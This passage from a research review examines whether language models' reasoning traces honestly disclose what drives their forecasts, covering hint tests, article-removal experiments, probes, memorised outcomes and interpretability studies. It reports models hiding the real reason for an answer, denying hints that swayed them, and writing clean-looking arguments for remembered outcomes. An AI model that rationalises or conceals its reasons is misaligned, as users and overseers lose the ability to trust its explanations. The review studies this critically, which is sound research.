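| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

When the inserted text contained an instruction to leave out an item, the models usually left it out. This is much stronger evidence that the answers depended causally on the trace than an increase in error would be, because unfamiliar text that merely disrupted the answers would be unlikely to remove that item so consistently. DeepSeek-R1 still listed the item in a substantial minority of cases, so even a direct statement in the trace did not fully determine the answer.

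The result may not carry over to forecasts. The inserted sentence stated a decision about the answer, which the models could carry out without any calculation. The closest equivalent for the shop would be "I must forecast lower sales." A forecaster's trace more often contains a claim about the data, such as "Sales fell by 4 from last year." To use that claim, the model has to turn it into four numbers while the prompt still contains a history that contradicts it. The experiment also tested only the effect of an inserted sentence, so it doesn't show whether the models' own reasoning produced their original lists. The models named Einstein more than 99% of the time without the insertion and might have done so without reasoning.

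The low admission rates describe the explanations each model gave afterwards. DeepSeek-R1's rates may be too low, because the follow-up questions seem to include cases where it had listed the item and had no omission to explain. The two Qwen models rarely listed the item, so this can't account for their results. Many replies gave unrelated reasons, such as a wish to include a range of scientific fields. Hao and colleagues describe this as concealment, and found strong internal activity along directions they associate with deception. But a model could also give a typical reason for leaving someone out without checking what its trace said.

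In this experiment, readers could find the real reason in the trace but usually not in the later explanation. A user who wants to know why a model forecast a fall in sales may therefore learn more from reading its original trace than from asking it afterwards.

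## What moves an event forecast and what the trace leaves out

Hao and colleagues edited the trace and watched the answer. To check disclosure with a hint test, a researcher edits the prompt instead.

Early versions of this test used multiple-choice questions. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added cues that pointed to a particular option. The models' answers shifted towards that option, but their reasoning didn't mention the cue. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) extended the test to models trained to reason at length. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), some of these models wrote that they saw no hint in the question, even though the hint had changed their answer.

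When Zaman and Srivastava repeated the test on small models, at least 80% of the traces omitted a hint that had changed the answer. To check whether these traces were merely incomplete, they sampled each question many times. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, it appeared in at least one of 16 traces from one model on nearly 90% of questions. A mention rate of 13% per trace would be enough to produce that result, and a user normally sees only one trace. When the hint was in metadata or formatting, sampling more traces made little difference.

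Traces unsurprisingly omit influences that are poor reasons for an answer, such as a professor's opinion or a stray formatting mark. But an event-forecasting prompt includes news articles for the model to use, so one might expect the trace to mention any that the model relies on.

### Removing one article at a time

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for event forecasting. Each question calls for a short answer in words, such as the court where a rapper will first appear on a terror charge. Most prompts include five news articles. The model writes a trace, then an answer and its probability that the answer is correct.

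For each of 354 questions, the procedure was as follows:

1. Generate three responses from the full prompt and average the stated probabilities.
2. Remove one article, generate three more responses and average again. The difference between the two averages is the shift in the forecast.
3. Measure how similar the three original traces are to each other, using shared words and matching runs of characters.
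4. Subtract the similarity between the original traces and those written without the article. A result of zero or less means that removing the article changed the text no more than rerunning the same prompt did.

This gave 1,303 pairs of prompts. The shift in the forecast was only weakly correlated with the change in the text (rank correlation 0.215, where 1 would mean that larger shifts always came with larger changes). In 460 pairs the probability moved by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of these (23%) the text changed no more than it ordinarily varies. Sarfati and colleagues call these cases "stealth influence".

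The 23% measures unchanged wording, not failure to disclose. Suppose a long trace about the shop's sales contains one sentence that names an article on the rival's closure as the main reason for a forecast of 80%. Removing the article might delete that sentence and leave the rest much as it was. The text measure could then show no change, even though the original trace disclosed the main reason for the forecast. A trace could also be completely reworded after the removal even if the original never mentioned the article. Sarfati and colleagues recorded whether traces cited the removed article, which is closer to measuring disclosure, but the 23% does not use that record.

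Sampling noise is a more serious problem. Suppose the stated probability varies between runs of the same prompt with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. The difference between two averages of three runs would have a standard deviation of 6.5 × √(2/3), or about 5.3 points. With no article removed, that difference would exceed five points about 35% of the time, the same share as 460 of 1,303. The real variation may be smaller, and some articles surely do matter. Sarfati and colleagues list a comparison with sampling noise among their aims but give no figure for it. When a removal has no real effect, the text measure should fall at or below zero about half the time, so noise in the probabilities would add many false cases of silent influence.

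The probability also refers to whichever answer the model gives. If removing an article changed the answer from one court to another, and the model stated 60% both times, the measured shift would be zero even though the forecast had changed. A yes-or-no question, such as whether the shop will sell more than 95, would avoid this problem.

### Adding a false article

In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one misleading article for each of 489 questions. The researchers added each article to the prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the traces cited it.

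| | Trace cites the false article | Trace does not cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast follows the article | 81.2% | 2.5% |
| Forecast does not follow it | 14.7% | 1.6% |

The forecaster accepted almost any plausible article, but it nearly always cited the ones it accepted, so a reader who knew the claim was false could have caught the error. The table counts a question as cited if any of its three traces mentions the article. A user with a single trace would catch slightly fewer errors, since 46 of the 1,227 individual responses that followed a false article (3.8%) did not mention it.

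Sarfati and colleagues warn against comparing these rates directly with the 23%, because the denominators differ. An injected article's influence is also easier to put into words than a real article's. An article written to push the forecast towards a wrong answer stands out, while a real article often repeats part of what the other four report, so removing it may lower the model's confidence a little without taking away any single argument. The injection result is still the better evidence on disclosure, because the judge looked for the article itself and not for a general change in wording. It shows that this model usually names a conspicuous source, but readers can't tell from the mention how far the source moved the probability.

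### What the probes can and cannot detect

Sarfati and colleagues also used probes to look for signs of influence inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained to estimate a quantity from a network's internal activations. They trained theirs on past forecasts, each labelled by whether the final answer was correct, and left the forecaster unchanged. The probe therefore estimates the chance that the answer is right, the same quantity that the model states at the end of its response.

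The probe was better calibrated than the model's stated probabilities. When the model stated a probability of about 93%, its answers were correct only 70% of the time, and when it stated about 75%, they were correct 44% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.093 for the stated probabilities and 0.044 for the best probe. Both ranked correct answers above wrong ones equally well, so the probe mainly corrects the model's overconfidence.

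The researchers then measured how much a similar probe's estimate changed when they removed or added an article. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the shifts in the forecast and went in the same direction in 84% of cases. The direction still matched in 79% of the 107 removals that seemed to leave the text unchanged. They call the probe a "lie detector" for the reasoning.

Comparing the probe's 0.565 with the text's 0.215 favours the probe in two ways. The probe's figure covers all 1,792 removals and additions, while the text's covers only the removals. The probe also estimates confidence, as the stated probability does, so those two should move together more closely than the stated probability and a count of shared words. A fairer comparison would use a language model that reads both traces and estimates how confident each one sounds.

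The probe may also pick up what the model has already written, since traces often contain a draft of the answer and the activations will reflect it. In a separate test on GLM-4.7-Flash, only 423 of 2,960 responses had no drafted answer in their reasoning and stated a usable confidence. On those responses, the probe's advantage in ranking answers was no longer statistically significant. The paper reports no such control for the forecaster in the article experiments. If chance variation makes one trace more confident than another, the probe's output and the stated probability will both rise, so the two would correlate even for articles that had no influence.

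Even a perfect correlation would not identify what moved the forecast, because the probe gives a single number that can't be traced to a particular article. To find an article's influence, the tester has to run the model with and without it, and the change in the stated probability then shows the influence without the probe. The correlation also doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads, which is equally true of probes on number sequences. "Lie detector" is therefore much too strong a name, although the probe would be useful for correcting stated confidence.

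### Answers given before any reasoning

Probes that used only the prompt ranked correct answers above wrong ones about as well as probes that also used the trace. This suggests that the model forms much of its forecast before it starts to reason. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on a larger model from the same family, Eternis-Forecaster 32B. For each question, they forced ten answers by supplying an empty reasoning block and compared them with ten ordinary answers.

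The forced answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67% of questions in the main test set. They matched on 64% of questions drawn from Al Jazeera's coverage in late 2025, and on 56% of questions in a set from early 2026 whose prompts contained almost no news. Stated confidence hardly depended on reasoning either, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between forced and reasoned confidence across questions in the main set.

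Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on the main set and by less on the other two. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, reasoning presumably replaced one wrong answer with another, which would explain how it can change so many answers but add so little accuracy.

The researchers also sorted the questions by how widely the model spread its probability over different forced answers.

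| Questions | Accuracy of forced answers | Accuracy after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Least spread | 54% | 56% |
| Middle third | 35% | 39% |
| Most spread | 9% | 13% |

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps only in the middle third, but the most uncertain third gained the same four points. The average gain across the table is about 3.3 points, not 1.9, so the two calculations must differ, though both gains are small.

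These results are good evidence that this model often has its answer before the trace begins. They don't show that reasoning had no effect on the 67% that matched, because a model can reach the same answer by two routes, as with the shop's 134, 154, 124, 144. The 67% could also understate how much is settled in advance, because even two batches of ordinary reasoned answers would not always have the same most common answer. The paper does not report how often they do.

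How early a model settles on an answer seems to depend on the task. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tracked DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b through their traces on two sets of multiple-choice questions. On general-knowledge questions, forced answers and probes revealed the final answer long before the text did. On graduate-level science questions, both methods started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on, and R1's text revealed the answer at a similar rate. Passages where a model reconsidered or backtracked occurred almost only in responses where the probes also showed large shifts, so such passages probably reflect something in the computation. Event questions may resemble the general-knowledge set when the news articles effectively contain the answer, and the science set when the forecast requires combining several base rates. An average over a whole test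 set would mix the two.

The article and probe experiments used the 8B model, while the forced answers came from the 32B model. Nobody has shown that a single model, let alone a frontier one, both fixes its forecast in advance and then omits the evidence behind it from the trace. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models tended to rely less on their traces, so the 8B model may well depend on its reasoning more than the 32B model's forced answers suggest.

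### Pretending not to know the outcome

If a model has an answer before it starts reasoning, that answer may come from the prompt or from memory. If the model remembers the outcome from its training text, an accurate trace would have to include something like "I remember that this happened." Researchers often ask models about past events and instruct them to ignore anything after a certain date, because waiting for new events to resolve is slow.

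Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether that instruction works. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. About 200 had resolved before the earliest training cutoff among the models, and about 275 after the latest. The models were told to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, so they had to pretend not to know the outcomes of the older questions. They really didn't know the outcomes of the newer ones.

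If the pretence worked, the models would score about equally on both groups of questions. Without the instruction, they seem to have averaged a Brier score of 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. The instruction closed 48% of that gap. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the training text covered elections and wars heavily.

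Human forecasts suggest that the older questions were not much easier. Predictions from the first two weeks of each Metaculus question scored 0.232 on the older group and 0.243 on the newer. The paper compares this difference of 0.011 with a model gap of 0.13, which appears to be the gap without the instruction. With the instruction, the reported gaps average about 0.07, still more than six times the human one.

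Someone reading the traces on the older questions would rarely have noticed information from after the cutoff. GPT-4o checked these traces for it and found none in about 98%. Human annotators agreed with its verdicts 94% of the time on a sample of 36.

A model in Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, helps to explain how memory can have a large effect on scores and leave so little in the text. It treats a contaminated forecast P as a mixture of the honest forecast H and the outcome Y, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

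P = (1 − w)H + wY.

The weight w is the strength of the memory. Since P − Y = (1 − w)(H − Y), the memory multiplies the Brier score by (1 − w)². With an honest score of 0.24, a weight of only 0.16 gives 0.24 × 0.84² ≈ 0.17, which reproduces the gap of 0.07. For an event that did happen, the same weight would raise an honest forecast of 50% to 58%. The trace for a 58% forecast can use the same base rates and caveats as the trace for a 50% forecast, so an auditor looking for forbidden dates would find none.

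Some of the gap between questions before and after the cutoff may come from legitimate background knowledge rather than memory of outcomes. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their training data ended, and compared each model's score with the crowd's. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, by up to 0.061. Their explanation is that a model knows more about the world close to its cutoff and that this knowledge goes stale.

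Li and colleagues have a partial answer to this objection. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1, whose training data ended that September, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that resolved after both models' training data ended, GPT-5.1 was slightly better, at 0.21 against 0.23. Each model's scores also worsened abruptly around its own cutoff, whereas stale knowledge should worsen them gradually. This is fairly good evidence of remembered outcomes, though quarterly averages of two models can't show exactly how abrupt the change was. Zhang and Stadie looked for jumps at the cutoff in other models, and five with a suspicious overall gap showed no significant jump. Memory very probably accounts for part of the 52%, but how much is uncertain.

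### Does training teach models to rationalise?

The gaps were largest for the three models that Li and colleagues classed as reasoning models, whose traces also looked the cleanest.

| With the instruction to ignore later knowledge | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in Brier score, direct answer requested | 0.086 | 0.064 |
| Gap in Brier score, reasoning requested | 0.097 | 0.067 |
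| Traces without later information | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Traces judged logically consistent | 99.4% | 96.7% |

Li and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, teaches models to write compliant arguments that lead to an outcome they remember. This is plausible because the reward does not depend on how the model reached the answer. But the evidence is weak because the study did not compare any model before and after such training.

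The two groups also differ in many other ways. The reasoning models are GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, while the others include the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-20b. A more capable model may just remember more. In the mixture model above, with an honest score of 0.24, the gaps of 0.067 and 0.097 correspond to weights of about 0.15 and 0.23. A modest difference in memory would explain these gaps even if the models all wrote their reasons in the same way. The classification is also doubtful, because Li and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b among the other models, whereas Boppana and colleagues studied it as a reasoning model.

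The shares of traces without later information also differ by only 0.6 percentage points, which is too little to support a claim about how training affects honesty. The reasoning models already had the larger gap when the prompt asked for a direct answer, so a written argument is not needed to produce it, unless the models reasoned in hidden text anyway. To test the inference properly, researchers would have to train copies of one model with and without rewards for correct answers, then compare them on events that both copies remember equally well.

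Rationalisation is hard to recognise by reading a trace, as one of the paper's case studies shows. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, arguing that ceasefires within a year are rare. Li and colleagues suspect that this argument rationalised a known outcome, but a careful forecaster who didn't know the outcome could have written the same thing. In the contrasting case, Gemini gave a 45% chance of a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by January 1, 2025. This is a poor example of real ignorance, because the paper lists the model's training data as running to January 2025 and the trace cites a report from November 2024.

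### Leaks that appear in the text

Some traces do reveal information the model was not supposed to use. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and wrote that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the accession. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured how common this is. They split each written rationale into separate claims, looked up when each claim first became public, and weighted each claim by its influence on the forecast. They estimated a claim's influence by showing the model different subsets of the other claims and averaging how much the forecast changed when they added that claim.

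On questions that had resolved before the models' training data ended, claims from after the permitted date made up 5.2% of this influence for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. On questions that resolved later, where the models could not have remembered the outcome, the figures were 0.6%, 0.5% and 0.2%. The method can detect remembered information, but only if it appears in the trace. Claude's low figure could mean that it relied less on remembered information or that it wrote less of it down.

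Asking the models to review their own reasoning for such claims cut Qwen's figure from 5.2% to 1.6%. Its accuracy, measured as one minus the Brier score, barely changed, from 80.5% to 79.9%. The deleted claims may have contributed little to the forecast, or the memory may have continued to affect it after the text no longer mentioned it. The claim-by-claim audit can't distinguish these explanations, so removing the claims from the trace doesn't show that the memory has stopped affecting the forecast.

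Leaks from web search were much easier to see. When the models could search with a date filter, late information made up 17% to 19% of the influence even on questions whose outcomes they could not have remembered, because pages with unreliable dates or later edits got through the filter. Retrieved text is probably more likely than a memory to appear in a trace, because it is already written out in the model's input.

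### Remembered economic series

*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o remembers widely published series by asking it for past values, given only the name of the series and the date. The table gives its average error for dates before and after its training data ended in October 2023.

| Series | Error before the cutoff | Error after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
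| S&P 500 daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| US unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| US inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| US GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |

Adding a short history to the prompt makes the memory harder to detect. When the prompt included the two previous closing values of the S&P 500, GPT-4o's average error was 0.50% before the cutoff and 0.64% after it. Both errors are small because yesterday's price is already a good guess for today's. But GPT-4o got the direction of the change right 81% of the time before the cutoff and only 54% after. Someone who looked only at the average error would conclude that the model was forecasting sensibly from the history in both periods.

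Telling GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 did not help either. For 98.0% of later quarters, it still judged correctly whether GDP growth would exceed 2.5%, compared with 40% of the few quarters after its real cutoff. Removing names and dates is not a reliable fix because the model could often work them out. After the researchers masked every name, number, place and date in the transcript of an earnings call, it still identified the furniture company, Ethan Allen, and the quarter and year. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts for past dates were comparable to standard benchmarks, but that forecasts collected in real time were largely inaccurate and stale.

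None of these recall tests examines the reasons a model gives. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) comes closest to testing whether models disclose their use of remembered history. Eliseev and Seleznev gave three open models the current US interest rate, inflation and GDP growth, and asked for an explanation followed by a forecast for one year ahead. One version of the prompt gave the true date, and the other gave the same figures but dated them February 2030. Both included an instruction to ignore any information from after a cutoff three years before the true date, except the figures provided. A model that followed this instruction should give the same range of forecasts in both versions.

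None of the three did. Across 80 dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version, the differences were most noticeable around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Some sensitivity to the date could be harmless, so Eliseev and Seleznev also compared far-future dates with each other. The forecasts also changed between those dates, but usually much less.

They then read samples of the explanations. Some openly used information from after the forecast date. In a forecast dated August 2008, for example, Qwen3 referred to the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009. DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations for November 2008 were harder to fault. Given growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%, the model often argued that such a low rate made a recession a greater danger than inflation. When the same figures were dated 2030, it treated inflation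 as the greater danger. Since both prompts gave the same low rate, the difference came from the date, probably because it brought in what the model had learned about the crisis, which many of the explanations never mentioned.

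## What the network computes when it continues a series

Changing the date in a prompt can show that a model's memory of a crisis affects its forecast, but not how the network turns the prompt into a number. To learn this, researchers study the network's activations, the values that each layer computes and passes to the next.

If a probe can read the shop's yearly rise of 4 from the activations at the end of the prompt, the information is available there, but the forecast may not depend on it. Activation patching tests whether it does. A researcher could run the model on a second series with a yearly rise of 10, copy the activations from one place in that run into the run on the original series, and see whether the forecast for the first quarter changes from 108 to 114. If it does, something in the copied activations affects the forecast. The activations may carry other information too, so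 the size and direction of the change matter.

### A repeated pattern of differences

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B* (Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies both methods to a small, 32-layer open model from Meta. The model's tokeniser turns every whole number from 0 to 999 into a single token, so each number in a series has its own position in the network.

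The model was given 29 numbers and had to produce the 30th. The first 16 numbers went up and down in steps of at most 9, and no step occurred twice. The series then jumped to a new level and repeated the steps in the same order. The table shows part of one example.

| First stretch | Second stretch | Step from the previous number |
|---|---|---|
| 403 | 436 | (start of the stretch) |
| 405 | 438 | +2 |
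| 400 | 433 | −5 |
| … | … | … |
| 411 | 444 | +7 |
| 417 | 450 | +6 |
| 409 | ? | −8 |

After 436, 438, 433, the last two steps are +2 and −5. The series started with the same two steps, so the earlier steps show what comes next. The series ends with a step of +6, from 444 to 450. The step from 411 to 417 was also +6, and a step of −8 followed it, so the answer is 450 − 8 = 442.

A model can't continue these series by copying tokens. Language models contain components called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the latest token and copy the token that followed it. But no number in these series appears twice, so there is no earlier 450 to find. Only the differences between the numbers repeat, and those aren't in the prompt.

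Across 10,000 series, the model's average error was 4.27. Repeating the last number would give an average error of about 5, because the steps average about 5 in size. Chowdhury and colleagues call the model's performance strong because its predictions explained 99.6% of the variance in the answers, but repeating the last number would explain more than 99.9% if the series were spread evenly from 0 to 999. The model therefore failed on many of the series. The patching experiments used 100 that it had solved exactly, so they show how it reaches correct answers but not how often it works this way.

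Linear probes could decode the step of −8 from the activations at 409, starting around the seventh layer. They could also decode the last number, 450, from the activations at its own position, though less accurately in later layers. The network processes text from left to right, so it had calculated the difference at 409 before any pattern began to repeat.

The patching experiment tested whether the model uses this difference:

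1. Run the model on the original series and store its activations.
2. Run it on a flat series of 29 copies of 100, in which every difference is zero.
3. During the flat run, replace the activations at one position, such as that of 409, with the stored ones. Also copy in the final token's "query", which determines the earlier positions that the model attends to.
4. Measure how much more likely the model becomes to answer 100 − 8 = 92.

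The probability of 92 rose sharply when the copied activations came from the position of 409, in the middle layers and above. Neither series contains 92, so the model can't have copied it. Most likely, the model retrieved the −8 and added it to 100. The result also counts against the possibility that the model added 33 to 409, which would work because every number in the second stretch is 33 higher than its counterpart in the first. If the model had used that method, copying in the activations at 409 would have made an answer near 409 or 442 more likely, not 92.

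Because the researchers supplied the query, this experiment doesn't show how the model finds the right position. In another test, they patched individual attention heads, the components that move information between positions, and checked which positions the influential heads attended to. The five most important positions were those of 444 and 450, which give the latest step; 417 and 409, which give the matching step and the one after it; and 436, where the repetition starts. A model that matches differences would need these positions.

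A similar procedure could forecast the shop's sales. The steps in the original series are +20, −30, +20, −6, +20, −30, +20. The last two steps, −30 and +20, occurred together once before, followed by −6. Repeating the steps from that −6 onward gives 108, 128, 98, 118. A trace might present this forecast as last year's sales plus 4. That would fit both the data and the forecast, but the procedure never calculates a yearly rise and doesn't need a trace.

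We don't know whether Llama would forecast real sales this way. The study tested one small model on clean, artificial integers, and the model predicted only the next value, with no reasoning trace. The steps between values in real data rarely repeat exactly, and the experiments didn't test how much noise the mechanism tolerates.

### How models add

The model's last operation in this task is addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers below 100 in Llama 3.1-8B and two models of similar size. They found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

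On the circle for 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so the position gives the last digit. To add 36 and 59, a model can add the turns for 6 and 9. The total is 216 + 324 = 540 degrees, or one and a half full turns, which ends at the position for 5. The line and the circle for 100 help place the sum at 95 rather than 85 or 105.

Patching supports this account. Activations reconstructed from the line and circles alone restored the correct answer almost as strongly as the full activations (7.21 against 8.34 on the researchers' scale). The reconstruction worked less well for multiplication by 1.5, so models probably use additional structure for other calculations.

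Researchers still dispute the details of how language models do arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in which specific neurons apply separate rules of thumb instead of one algorithm. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also treats a unified account of arithmetic as an open problem. By contrast, Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1-8B that works on circular representations. The model may use the same module to add a retrieved difference to the last value of a series, but Chowdhury and colleagues did not test this.

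A model's own account of its arithmetic can be wrong. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59. One pathway in the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of calculating.

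That explanation came after the answer, so it is only indirect evidence about reasoning traces. The same study also examined some traces. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its activations contained the intermediate step in the trace, the square root of 64. For the cosine of a large number, its trace described a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of it. When given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to it.

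These are a few illustrative cases, and the method captures only a fraction of the computation, so the network may have done the missing calculation without the method detecting it. Still, working backwards would be a serious problem in a forecaster, because a model could start from a remembered or copied value of 134 and then write about a level shift to justify it. By contrast, a trace that contains "104 plus 4 is 108" but doesn't explain how the network adds omits only a detail that few readers need.

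### Copying earlier stretches

A network can also continue a series by copying earlier values, without doing any addition. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, tested a rule that takes the last few values, finds the earlier stretch that resembles them most, and copies what came next. If the rule uses the shop's last two values, 94 and 114, the closest earlier pair is 90 and 110. The rule then copies the values after that pair, so the forecast is 104, 124, 94 and 114.

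Copying values gives the forecast for a one-time step, whereas copying differences gives the forecast for a trend. A trace might present the choice as a judgement about the shop's growth when it depended on which of the two the network copied.

The rule formalises the copying that the foundation model Chronos often appears to do when it forecasts chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow quickly. On simulated data from 135 such systems, the rule was more accurate than Chronos and five other foundation models, and it used about a millionth of Chronos's computation. It also had the lowest average error on measurements from electronic circuits and on heart recordings, though two foundation models beat it on simulated turbulence.

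Chronos did better than the copying rule when the history was short, so it must have other strategies too. Zhang and Gilpin point to its ability to continue a local trend. The copying rule can't do this because it only forecasts values that have already occurred.

The evidence that networks copy is that their forecasts resemble earlier stretches of the data. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that induction heads could explain both the copying and why models trained on text can forecast, but they didn't look for these heads in a network. Their suggestion fits the "Copy-Paste Repeat" failures in DeepSeek-R1's forecasts, which occurred even though R1 wrote a trace first.

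### Trends and level shifts inside foundation models

Researchers can check whether a time-series foundation model's activations contain the concepts people use to describe a series, even though the model writes no trace. Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, generated artificial series with known properties and trained linear probes on two models, Chronos and MOMENT. The probes recovered trends and level shifts well, usually from the second layer onwards. Changes in the spread of the values were easier to recover from deeper layers. Mixtures of cycles, and cycles that speed up or slow down, were the hardest to recover. The models may still represent these cycles, because a linear probe can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form.

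The findings on combinations, such as a trend with a level shift, are less clear. The paper's abstract reports that probes trained on single properties did worse on combined ones. Its conclusion emphasises that the activations for a combination were close to the sum of the activations for its parts. Both could be true, because activations can be close to that sum overall and still differ from it in the details that a probe uses.

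In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) tested whether Chronos uses such information by deleting parts of its activations. Mishra used sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many separate features, and labelled each feature by its response to artificial series. Deleting 64 features in a middle layer of the part of Chronos that reads the history raised the forecast error from 2.61 to 25.32. Mishra labelled 1,024 features in that layer as responding to upward level shifts and only 45 as responding to seasonality, and concludes that Chronos relies on detecting abrupt changes rather than recurring patterns.

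The experiment is good evidence that the middle layer matters, but weaker evidence that level shifts are the reason. Features were chosen for deletion without regard to their labels, and about three quarters of the features in that layer had no label. All the tests used a single family of datasets.

Mishra also reports that all 392 deletions of a single feature increased the error. Mishra takes this as proof that every feature matters, but most of the increase probably came from the autoencoder's imperfect copy of the activations, which seems to have replaced the originals in every test. In the last layer of the same part of Chronos, deleting any one of 200 features raised the error by almost the same amount, about 2.37, and deleting more and more of them, up to all 200, left it practically unchanged (3.59 at the start and 3.58 at the end).

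### Where the reasoning happens

Networks can evidently do some numerical calculations without writing anything down, but researchers disagree about how far this applies to the longer problems for which models write traces. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that the default assumption should be that reasoning happens in the activations and the text shows only part of it. The alternatives are that the reasoning happens in the text itself, or that writing a trace helps mainly by giving the model more computation.

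Wang compared methods that alter the activations, the written reasoning or the amount of computation, giving each equal resources. Altering the activations worked best on school maths problems, by 1.9 points. Altering the text worked best on questions that required following a written search plan, by 2.3 points, and extra computation worked best on harder maths, by 3.4 points. These comparisons show which changes improve a model's accuracy, but not necessarily where an unaltered model does its reasoning.

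A more direct test damaged either the relevant activations or the text while leaving the other intact. Damaging the activations did more harm on the school maths problems, but damaging the text did more on the questions with a written plan. The paper's title is therefore too strong, and Wang presents the claim as a working assumption that some tasks will contradict.

Boppana and colleagues found some support for both sides. They compared how quickly a probe of the model's activations and a language model reading the trace became more accurate at predicting the final answer. A gap near zero between the two rates means that the activations and the text progress together. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on general-knowledge questions and only 0.012 on graduate-level science. For gpt-oss-120b, the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227, so a considerable mismatch remained even on the harder questions.

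Two of R1's traces illustrate the difference. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe predicted R1's final answer with over 90% confidence from the start. On a question about Python code, the probe first predicted the answer for Python 2, then switched when R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3.

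The main reply to Wang is that some problems need more steps in sequence than the network's fixed number of layers allows, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Wang acknowledges theoretical support for this from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024). He also cites Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), who found that traces are more useful for detecting harmful behaviour when the behaviour requires complex step-by-step reasoning.

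But the text a model needs to write may not describe its calculation. Pfau and colleagues (2024) found that meaningless filler tokens could provide much of the benefit of written reasoning on some tasks. Lanham and colleagues found no such benefit from rows of dots, so the effect seems to depend on the model and the task.

Numeric forecasts are a special case because the model can use each value it writes to calculate the next. Once it has written 108 for the shop, it can add 20 to get 128 and then subtract 30 to get 98. It could continue for 96 values without a reasoning trace. A trace is more likely to matter when even the first value requires a long calculation, such as removing a seasonal pattern from months of data and then adjusting for a plant closure.

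A model's next value may also be largely fixed before it writes the first digit. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) had Llama-2-7B continue artificial series without a reasoning trace. They trained probes to predict the model's forecast from its activations at the last comma. For series with values between −1 and 1, the probe predicted the model's average forecast with a mean squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.035 when using the series average as the prediction and 0.087 when using the last value. Similar probes could estimate how widely the model's forecasts would vary.

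Piskorz and colleagues conclude that the activations already contain much of the numerical reasoning. But their probes were small neural networks, which could have learned to calculate the forecast themselves even if the activations held only a good summary of the series. Patching could test whether the model uses the value that a probe finds.

### Following a forecast from the data to the number

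No published study appears to have followed the computation behind a real forecast and its reasoning trace from the input to the final number. This would take an enormous amount of work with current methods. Anthropic needed a few hours of human effort to understand the computation for prompts of tens of words, but a reasoning trace can run to thousands of words and a forecast to 96 values. The networks in these studies are also much smaller or older than the best current forecasters.

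Even a smaller experiment on the shop would be informative. Researchers could repeat the test that changes the yearly rise in the trace from 4 to 10, but patch in only that number's activations from a run with the edited trace.

They could then keep the original trace and instead patch in activations for the past sales from a run on data that do rise by 10 a year. If the forecast moved only after this change, the model would be continuing the series directly from the data, as Llama did with the repeated differences. If each change moved the forecast, the sizes of the shifts would indicate how much it relied on the trace and on the data.

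## How training shapes the reasoning a forecaster writes

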